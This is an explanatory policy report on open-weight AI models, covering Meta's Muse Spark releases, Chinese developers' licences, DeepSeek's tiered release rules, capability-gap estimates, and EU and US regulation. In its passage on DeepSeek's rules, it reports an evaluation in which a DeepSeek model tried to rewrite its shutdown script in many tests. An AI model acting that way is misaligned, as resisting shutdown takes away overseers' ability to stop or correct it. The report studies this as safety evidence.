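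Cost is a less convincing explanation for the decision to close Muse Spark, because Meta, like Google, pays for its AI mostly from advertising. Meta will still want to earn back some of what it spends on its models. Its capital spending was about $72 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres and servers, and in January 2026 it forecast between $115 billion and $135 billion for the year. By August it had its own API and a coding agent, Muse Code, which competes with products from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Zuckerberg could no longer argue, as he did in 2024, that giving models away cost Meta nothing. The need for money may better explain the hosting rule.

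The change of leadership clearly mattered in 2025. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the best-known defenders of open models, announced in November that he was leaving. Because the new team had not built its reputation on Llama, it could close a model with less embarrassment. But that team, under the same two men, published two models within months, so a preference for secrecy among the new managers can't fully explain the decision to close one.

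### Lobbying for open models

Meta has also tried to persuade governments to leave open models alone. In December 2023 it and IBM founded the AI Alliance with more than 50 companies, universities and other organisations. Gizmodo called it a lobbying coalition for Meta's "particular brand" of open source. The alliance also does technical work, but Meta gains when universities and other companies make the same case to legislators.

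In 2024 Meta opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, partly because it thought the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models. The governor vetoed it. Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying the federal government that year. Companies must disclose which subjects they lobby on but not how much they spend on each, so the disclosures don't show how much Meta spent on lobbying about open models.

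One of the requests to the US government in Zuckerberg's August essay concerned distillation, or training on another model's answers. He wants the government to protect "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe". OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

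Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 had forbidden this. Meta dropped the ban two years before the essay, so Zuckerberg may have changed his mind. But the principle also suits a company trying to catch up, because it can learn more from its rivals' answers than they can from its own.

*Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he also criticised American "restrictions" that help foreign laboratories. The release gave this argument some force because Meta could now point to a strong American open model that new rules might harm. In September Mozilla wrote that Washington had recently "debated a ban and declined it". Meta's release may have helped, but there is no evidence that it changed the outcome.

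European law may have given Meta another reason to publish weights. Kitson connects Muse Spark Open with the EU's exemptions for open models, although a model whose licence has commercial limits may not qualify for them.

### Whether "open source" ever stopped Meta from closing a model

Meta's own idea of openness is not known to have ever stopped it from closing a model. The Llama licences bound only the models' users. Zuckerberg gave reasons for openness in his essays but kept the right to decide when they applied. Developers could complain when Meta made Muse Spark a closed model, but they had no promise to enforce.

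Meta's safety framework had more influence. It made the release of a high-risk model conditional on safeguards, some of which only a hosted service can provide. If Wang's account is right, the framework was a real obstacle to publishing Muse Spark, although Meta wrote it and can revise it.

Meta's August promise about Muse Spark 1.2 is the statement most likely to have constrained the company to be more open. It named a model and gave a rough date, so anyone could check whether Meta kept it, and breaking it would have damaged the company's case in Washington. But Meta probably made the promise because it had already decided to publish the model.

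Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releasing future models and review whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open does not mention a review by the board. As Zuckerberg described it, the board can find a release unsafe but, like OpenAI's safety committee, has no stated power to make the company publish a model.

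The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports that in September Zuckerberg said some laboratories were training more advanced models "and then not even releasing them", which he called "quite dangerous". Kitson finds this hard to reconcile with the closed Muse Wonder. In Zuckerberg's defence, he was complaining about models that the public cannot use at all, and Meta has launched Muse Wonder. But in 2024 he argued that people need their own copy of a model so that no company can restrict what they build with it, and Muse Wonder's users do not have one.

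## Chinese developers: open weights as company strategy and national policy

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI developed Kimi K3, the open-weight model that outscored Meta's Muse Spark Open at coding. Moonshot's Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the retail and cloud company that makes the Qwen models. Chinese developers have often published the weights of their best models, while OpenAI, Google and Meta keep theirs closed.

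These companies use "open" to mean that anyone can download the weights. DeepSeek calls its approach 开源权重, literally "open source weights", though it does not publish everything OSI's definition requires.

### Why the best open models are Chinese

Chinese developers started behind their foreign competitors. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and ChatGPT appeared a month later, which led Chinese commentators to ask how their companies could compete. Many labs first built on Meta's Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). By the end of 2025, Chinese models seemed to have matched or even passed foreign ones.

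The shortage of chips is one reason to publish model weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that a company with too few chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model for users on their own chips. Publication also brings a little-known start-up attention from investors and recruits, as it did for DeepSeek when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic already had that attention, and publishing their weights could have lost them paying customers.

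Chinese open models drew attention before they were much use at work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable tasks, but that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic's fortune.

### DeepSeek gives away the model and sells the service

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in 2023, said in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 暗涌 that a closed model gives a company only a temporary lead, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was what its staff had learned. He regarded publishing as more a cultural choice than a commercial one, and said it earned respect and attracted talented people. In 2016, Sutskever also mentioned recruitment as a reason for OpenAI to share its science, but he expected the company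 to share less later.

In a notice to its users, DeepSeek describes the aim more grandly, as promoting "technological inclusivity through openness, transparency, and security".

DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them as long as they keep the copyright notice. It also publishes technical reports on many of its models, but it withholds the training data and the complete training code. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases met the Open Source Initiative's requirement on data.

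High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang co-founded, paid for DeepSeek's early work, so the company did not depend on sales at first. DeepSeek earns money by running its models for customers through an API. Any other company can host the same weights and keep all the revenue, which limits what DeepSeek can charge.

DeepSeek has begun to test that limit. On 3 August 2026 it overtook Google as the most requested developer on OpenRouter, where Google had led for 51 weeks. On 16 August it raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their old level, the first such rise for an open model, according to Mozilla. Customers could move to another host without changing models.

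### Alibaba and Moonshot

Alibaba, like Google, publishes the weights of some models and sells access to others. It offered Qwen 3.6-Plus only through an API, according to BestHub. On 4 December 2026 it released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to a headline listed in TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). That model has 35 billion parameters, one-eightieth as many as Kimi K3.

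Alibaba can fund Qwen from its other businesses, and a firm that builds on a free Qwen model may later rent Alibaba's computers to run it. Alibaba also has an interest in the success of a competitor, Moonshot, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as "an Alibaba-sponsored start-up".

Moonshot earns money partly through its licences. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified MIT licence that required large companies to display the model's name in their products. Maffulli (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, brought this to OSI's mailing list. ("Badgeware" is software whose licence makes users advertise its maker.)

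The terms for K3 affect more companies. Moonshot published K3's weights in July 2026, and Willison (2026) noticed in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot no longer called the licence "modified MIT". A company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can resell K3 as a cloud service. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

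| Model | Licence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | MIT | Keep the copyright notice |
| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | Display "Kimi K2" in a product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Sign an agreement before reselling it as a cloud service, if annual revenue exceeds $20 million |
| MiniMax M2.7 | "MIT-style", according to its maker | Get written permission for any commercial use |

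A hosting company that earns $3 million a month could sell access to K2 without displaying the model's name, unless it had more than 100 million users. The same company needs a contract to sell access to K3, because it earns $36 million a year, which is above the $20 million threshold. Meta set the same threshold for Muse Spark Open less than three months later.

The rule lets Moonshot earn money from its hosting competitors. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, so few customers can run it themselves.

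### What Beijing means by openness

President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster warns against treating this as unconditional support for publishing weights. Xi then turned to security and control, and ended by calling for better measures against losing control of AI. The phrase "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 government plan, which predates today's kind of language model and used the phrase to mean sharing technology in general.

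The government made its position more specific on 16 October, when China's Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or need permission to export (商务部, 2026). The Ministry of Commerce told journalists that the controls would keep technology safe and controllable and make it benefit humanity. OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their products in almost the same words.

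The draft is lenient towards open models. For AI technologies on the restricted list, it would work like this:

| What the developer does | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Publishes the technology as open source | Automatic licence, in most cases as soon as the developer files |
| Installs a model on a customer's machines abroad | Counts as an export and needs a licence |
| Installs a model on its own cloud abroad | Counts as an export, but can get an automatic licence |
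| Offers a model through an API or app | Does not count as exporting the model |

The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open source or academic papers. The ministry also promised to support AI in developing countries and to make exports easier between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

But even an automatic licence requires the developer to tell the government what it is about to publish. The draft would also ban some exports, including technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code, and restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws. A general model can do both, so the effect on the strongest models will depend on the technical thresholds and how officials apply them. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad.

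Officials had apparently considered something stricter. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced models, partly because of concern about American models such as Mythos. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that regulation might soon change. The October draft exempts APIs, so it would leave foreigners with most of the access they have now.

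Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will make Beijing stop open releases. The best models need hardware worth millions of dollars, and the state already monitors the platforms a dissident would need to reach people. He thinks a cyber threat to China's interests is a more plausible reason for Beijing to stop them.

### DeepSeek writes down when it will not publish

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its rules for releasing models. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but for the first time described conditions under which it would withhold them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that permission to offer a model as a service no longer implies permission to publish its weights.

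DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over the AI. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes three levels:

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish them after ordinary checks.
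- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close they come to fixed "red lines", put safeguards in place, test the model without the filters it uses on its own service, and get its ethics committee's approval.
- L3 models match or beat the leading closed ones. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless its analysis finds a safety margin below the red lines and it records that margin internally.

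Requiring tests without filters is sensible because people who download the weights don't get the filters. In a recent evaluation by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without filters and 12% of those with them.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. (DeepSeek relies on expert judgment, not fixed scores.) A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is at L2 and needs special approval. If Moonshot then releases an open-weight model that scores 72, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only the ordinary checks, although it is just as dangerous as before. DeepSeek plans to record how much its releases add to the total risk as well as the marginal risk. This may help, but the red-line analysis is required only at L2 and above.

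DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but does not have to. DeepSeek promises to keep the people who test a model separate from those who release it, but it does not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins.

According to 程, DeepSeek also says that its licences and acceptable-use terms cover the four kinds of harm. But the MIT licence doesn't prohibit any use. DeepSeek would have to change the licence or add terms to it before it could forbid people who download a model from using it for cyberattacks.

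The document disappeared from DeepSeek's website on 4 December, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which drew on copies that users had saved. DeepSeek may simply be revising it. The company has not yet released a major model under the new rules.

刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that AI companies will strictly follow safety rules they write for themselves when those rules conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek may now face that conflict more often. Her outlet, Yicai, reported in November that 31 investors had emerged in a DeepSeek funding round, though Liang kept control.

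Alibaba and Tencent have said they will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, although someone with the weights may be able to train some of that ability back in.

### How far behind the open models are

Most estimates put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, but researchers measure the gap in different ways.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index and uses it to estimate how long ago closed models reached the open models' current level. It found that since January 2026 open models have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated a lag of three months and 7 points, so its figures show no sign that the gap is closing.

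Mozilla's estimate that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months uses data from the evaluation group METR on the longest tasks that models can finish half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. For closed models, the maximum length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can do tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. When the best closed model could manage a 12-hour task, the best open one could manage a task of about seven hours.

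Mozilla also found that the length of the tasks open models can complete is growing faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This fragile prediction comes from what Mozilla calls a simplified reproduction, and Epoch AI's figures don't support it.

Hugging Face estimates that open models trail closed ones by two to five months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares each open model with the first closed model that scored as well, and matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which is 3.4 months older. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 on the same index, against 51 for GLM-5.2. The method measures how much earlier an equivalent closed model came out, so it doesn't show how long an open model will take to reach the current leader.

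*How far behind are open models?* points out another bias, which would make the gap look too large. The first model to pass a threshold is often one that got a lucky score, and closed models get more chances at this because companies usually test more of them than open models. But the true gap may be larger, because none of these comparisons can include a model that a laboratory keeps entirely to itself, such as the one OpenAI used for its mathematics in October.

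The lag also varies widely by skill, which an average does not show. Kimi K3 entered one ranking of website coding in first place. In a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in hacking, the skill that most worries companies that withhold models.

### Distillation and what companies let others see

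Some of this progress may depend on access to closed models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, can save a developer a lot of time and money, but it can't by itself explain a model that beats every closed rival at a task, as K3 did in website coding.

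The dispute has made closed companies more secretive about their models' output as well as their weights. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons, and Anthropic screens requests to Fable for signs of distillation. DeepSeek, by contrast, published R1's full reasoning, allowed anyone to train on it, and released smaller models that it had made by training Qwen and Llama on R1's output.

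If the accusations are right, selling access to a model helps rivals copy some of its abilities. A developer that wanted to slow the spread of a dangerous ability would then have to restrict the service too, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### What Chinese releases mean for withholding elsewhere

An American company that withholds a model no better than Kimi K3 protects almost nobody, because an attacker can download K3. It also deprives its own users of a model they could adapt and keep. Anthropic defended Fable with a similar argument during the export-control dispute. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, goes further and accuses the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition" (ChinaTechNews, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026).

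This argument does not apply to a model that is clearly ahead. If open models are six or seven months behind in hacking, withholding such a model could give defenders about half a year to fix the flaws it finds. That is close to the delay Shevlane thought OpenAI had gained with GPT-2, but far short of the years Anthropic expected defenders to need.

Supporters of shared limits draw the opposite conclusion from the same releases. If every company may publish any model no more dangerous than the best open one, one company's decision to go further lowers the standard for all the others. DeepSeek's L1 rule and Anthropic's reasoning about marginal risk both work this way. Only a fixed limit for everyone would stop this, and it would have to cover both American and Chinese developers because weights cross borders in minutes.

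There is some basis for a common limit on publishing weights. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and those red lines don't change when a rival publishes something. The developers would probably still disagree about where to set the limit. A limit just above Kimi K3 wouldn't affect OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't publish their best weights, but it could stop Moonshot from publishing its next model.

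## Laws that treat open models differently: the European Union and the United States

A developer in the EU has fewer legal duties if its model counts as free and open source. In the United States, as of August 2026, the developer of an open-weight model could skip a government review that officials expected of the best closed models. Officials in both places have therefore had to define "open", and they chose different tests.

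### What falls away in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that many operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so the law reaches some fairly small developers.

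| Duty | Most free and open-source models | Open-source models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
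| Test for serious risks and reduce them, report incidents, and secure the model | No | Yes |

The European Commission (2025) explained the reasoning in guidelines published that July. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use has already been fairly transparent, so the law requires less documentation from it. But the developer may have revealed little about its training data or whether it respected copyright, so its duties on both remain.

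This reasoning also suggests why models with systemic risk lose the exemption. Being open about a dangerous model doesn't make it less dangerous.

The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. By that estimate, a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text would need 3.6 × 10^25 and lose the exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced models, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is less capable than those.

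Some of the extra duties are poorly suited to models with published weights. The developer must protect the model from theft, though anyone can download it, and must report serious incidents, though it can't see what people do with their copies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a developer recall a model from the market, but that would not delete the copies people already have. So for an open-weight model, the tests a developer runs before publication matter much more than anything it does afterwards.

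### Three licences under the Commission's test

To qualify for the exemption, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The guidelines list terms that disqualify a licence, such as those that restrict use to research, ban redistribution, apply only above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

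| Licence | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 or standard MIT | gpt-oss, Gemma 4, DeepSeek R1 | Qualifies |
| Meta's Llama licences | Llama 3.1 | Does not qualify |
| Modified MIT | Kimi K2 | Probably qualifies |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are easy cases because they require users to do little more than keep the legal notices. DeepSeek can charge for its API without losing the exemption because nobody has to buy API access to use the weights.

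The Llama licences do not qualify because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. The guidelines give almost exactly this rule as an example of a disqualifying term. The rule disqualifies the licences even though it affects very few companies.

Kimi K2 is harder to classify. Moonshot requires products with many users or high revenue to display the model's name. The Commission accepts terms that require credit to the developer, but Moonshot's requirement applies only above a certain size and goes beyond a copyright notice. The licence probably qualifies, because a company that passes the threshold needs no new permission and pays nothing.

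Moonshot's later licence for Kimi K3 almost certainly does not qualify for the EU exemption, because larger hosting companies must sign a separate agreement before they can resell the model. Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open contain a similar rule, so the exemption probably does not explain why Meta published that model.

The Commission also treats some free models as paid. In its view, a developer is charging for a model if it offers the model only on its own website, next to paid advertisements. A developer is also charging if it collects personal data from people who download the model, unless it uses the data strictly for security.

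A model can pass the EU's test and still fail OSI's definition of open source AI, as OpenAI's gpt-oss does, because the EU doesn't require developers to release training code and requires only a summary of the training data. The EU is also more willing than OSI to accept bans on harmful uses, provided they are proportionate and don't unfairly single out particular users. A licence like BLOOM's, which OSI rejects, might therefore satisfy the Commission.

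The Commission consulted developers, researchers, civil society groups and public authorities on the guidelines between 22 April and 22 May 2025, and took advice from the member states. Meta may have argued for its limit on large companies, but the Commission did not accept it.

There is little evidence that the exemption has led developers to change their licences. Google moved Gemma to Apache 2.0 in April 2026, four months before the Commission could impose fines, but it presented the change as a convenience for developers. The duties it might avoid are also a small burden for a company with a large legal staff.

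### From monitoring to a voluntary review

American policy on open weights began with a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, on powerful models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA considered restricting such models, monitoring them while preparing to act, or accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and recommended that the government not restrict the weights "at this time".

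The main reason, according to NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024), is that open weights make AI available to small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals. The agency wanted officials to collect evidence, evaluate it and then act if necessary, possibly by limiting access to later models. It admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. This was a serious weakness in a plan that depended on monitoring. Even a well-staffed agency could restrict only later models if it noticed a danger after a model's weights were published.

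OpenAI was among those who sent comments to NTIA. The Open Technology Institute, a programme of the think tank New America, welcomed NTIA's report in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), arguing that open models can benefit competition, research and public safety.

The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which supported open source AI as part of the competition with China. TBPN Digest's *White House releases AI action plan shifting from safety-first to growth* (2025) suggested that Meta's Llama could become the American champion against Qwen and DeepSeek. The plan did not require Meta to take on that role, and nine months later Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights.

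By then, officials were more worried about hacking. The White House prepared an executive order on advanced models in May 2026 but withdrew it before President Trump signed it. Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly called to lobby against it, although Tech Jacks Solutions' *No Gate, Just Sharing* (2026) notes that the White House did not confirm the calls. It is unclear how much the text changed afterwards. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, an earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes the draft postponed in late May as nearly identical to the final order. Both could be right if the White House weakened the order before postponing the signing.

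The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order Trump signed on 2 June, directs officials to set a classified threshold for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass this threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for publishing or releasing a model.

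The order does not mention open models. As worded, it would cover any model that was good enough at hacking, including one with open weights.

### The August framework

The exemption for open models came two months later, in the voluntary framework that officials wrote to carry out the order. They went through it with company staff on 4 August 2026 but did not publish it, so outsiders know its contents only from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

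According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a model now had to be closed, have state-of-the-art abilities, and pose a national security risk to count as covered. The framework lacked clear definitions of the last two terms. It also included a statement that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release.

That statement changes little, because nobody can recall published weights anyway. The decision to leave open models out of pre-release review matters far more.

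Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the framework was most likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and Musk's SpaceX might not have to submit anything, because their models might not be advanced enough. For participating companies, the review involves up to 30 days of government testing, with secure storage, detailed logs and limits on which employees can use the model.

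Companies can refuse, but executives told Ramkumar that refusing would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem. They had reason to worry, because in June the government had used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of Fable and Mythos. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, thought this order would damage the administration's own plan to export American AI. OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials finished the framework, so the process changed a release decision before it was complete, despite having no legal force. The delayed release was probably GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had held back in June at the government's request.

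The exemption helped Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models and sells the chips that run other companies' models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia staff took part in the meetings. The week before, the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Huang is a well-known advocate of open models, so he may well have influenced the exemption, but it isn't known what he asked for.

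The exemption may not last. Officials told the companies on 4 August that they might add open models later, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing *WIRED*, reported that the White House was preparing to include open models once they matched the best closed ones.

The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so developers who were not at the meetings could not check whether the rules had changed. Stan wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. Nolan (2026) reported that critics warned the secrecy could give some companies a head start.

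Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying they were still changing the document. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, replied that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. He seems right, because knowing which models must be tested isn't enough to let a company cheat on a hacking test.

### Whether to restrict Chinese models

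The framework was never likely to deal with Chinese models, because it depends on companies that want a good relationship with the US government. Officials have considered other ways to limit them:

- adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list that restricts trade with the companies on it;
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach;
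- issuing official advice against using Chinese models.

An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and some officials renewed their push for what *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) called de facto bans.

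Axios thought a ban on open-weight models could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Lawfare, Axios's source close to the administration also said that leading AI laboratories or their allies were lobbying for such a ban. This serious accusation comes from a single anonymous source, and the laboratories' obvious commercial motive does not show that they or their allies lobbied for a ban.

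A ban would also be hard to enforce because people can download the weights, as Uko (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. Z.ai (Zhipu) is already on the Entity List, and its weights are still freely available.

How much a ban could achieve depends on the danger it is meant to address. Important companies, such as American banks, would probably obey a ban, so it could stop them from relying on a model that Beijing might influence or withdraw, but criminals would ignore it. Making hosts liable would similarly affect companies that run the models openly but not people who run them in secret.

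The evidence on models' hacking ability changed within a few months. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other leading models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In September, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview.

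The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited that finding in a joint report on 20 November and concluded that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months before the finding, so on this evidence the gap had shrunk by a month at most. The developer that made the comparison also competes with Z.ai. The committees' more worrying claim is that anyone can strip the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

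They also described a real attack in late September and early October, when someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American ban would not have prevented the attack.

The committees had asked Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor about their use of Chinese models. They found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. Their first recommendations are to build an American alternative and find out which models companies are running. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over its open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response that relied on procurement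 bans, technical defences and domestic competition.

### What a developer gains by publishing

An exemption for open models gives developers a reason to publish weights, and they can't take the weights back if the rules or the risks change. The size of this incentive depends on how a developer makes money.

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary company that earns $900 million a year from its API, has a new model that is very good at hacking. If it keeps the model closed, it may have to wait 30 days for the government's review. It would lose less than 30 days of revenue, or about $74 million, because customers would keep paying for its older model. If it publishes the weights, it could lose most of the $900 million every year, so it would be foolish to publish just to avoid the wait.

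A company that earns money from chips or advertising loses much less by publishing a model, and may have planned to publish it anyway. For such a company, the exemption removes a reason to test the model first. The exemption will therefore probably affect how carefully developers publish open models more than how many they publish. In the EU the incentive is smaller still, because the duties the exemption removes are mostly paperwork.

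Supporters of lighter rules argue that open weights let outsiders study a model, give customers an alternative to a few large companies, and let small developers build on models they could not afford to train themselves. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). That fear is reasonable because few companies can train the best models.

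The argument about small developers is stronger in Europe, where the AI Act can cover a model with only a billion parameters. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The American review was meant only for the most capable models, which small companies can rarely afford to train. Most outside scrutiny, though also valuable, starts after publication, too late to stop the release.

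The main objection is that the exemption depends on how a model is released, not on how dangerous it is. If two American companies build models that are equally good at hacking, one closed and one open, officials expect to test only the closed model, even though its developer can switch it off and the open model's developer can't.

The exemption makes a difference only when an open model is capable enough to need a review, since a model below the threshold doesn't need an exemption. This weakens the possible defence that open models are less capable than the best closed ones, which *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) noted when it reported the exemption. A better defence is that "state-of-the-art" is so vague that developers of open models might hold back harmless releases for fear that they would qualify. Publishing a clear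 threshold would solve that problem without exempting the most dangerous models.

The EU's rule mostly avoids the objection, because an open model with systemic risk has the same duties as a closed one. But the rule relies on the amount of computing used in training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If the White House extends its review to the most capable open models, it will come closer to the European approach. The review would still be voluntary, and a developer that declined it could publish the weights the same day.
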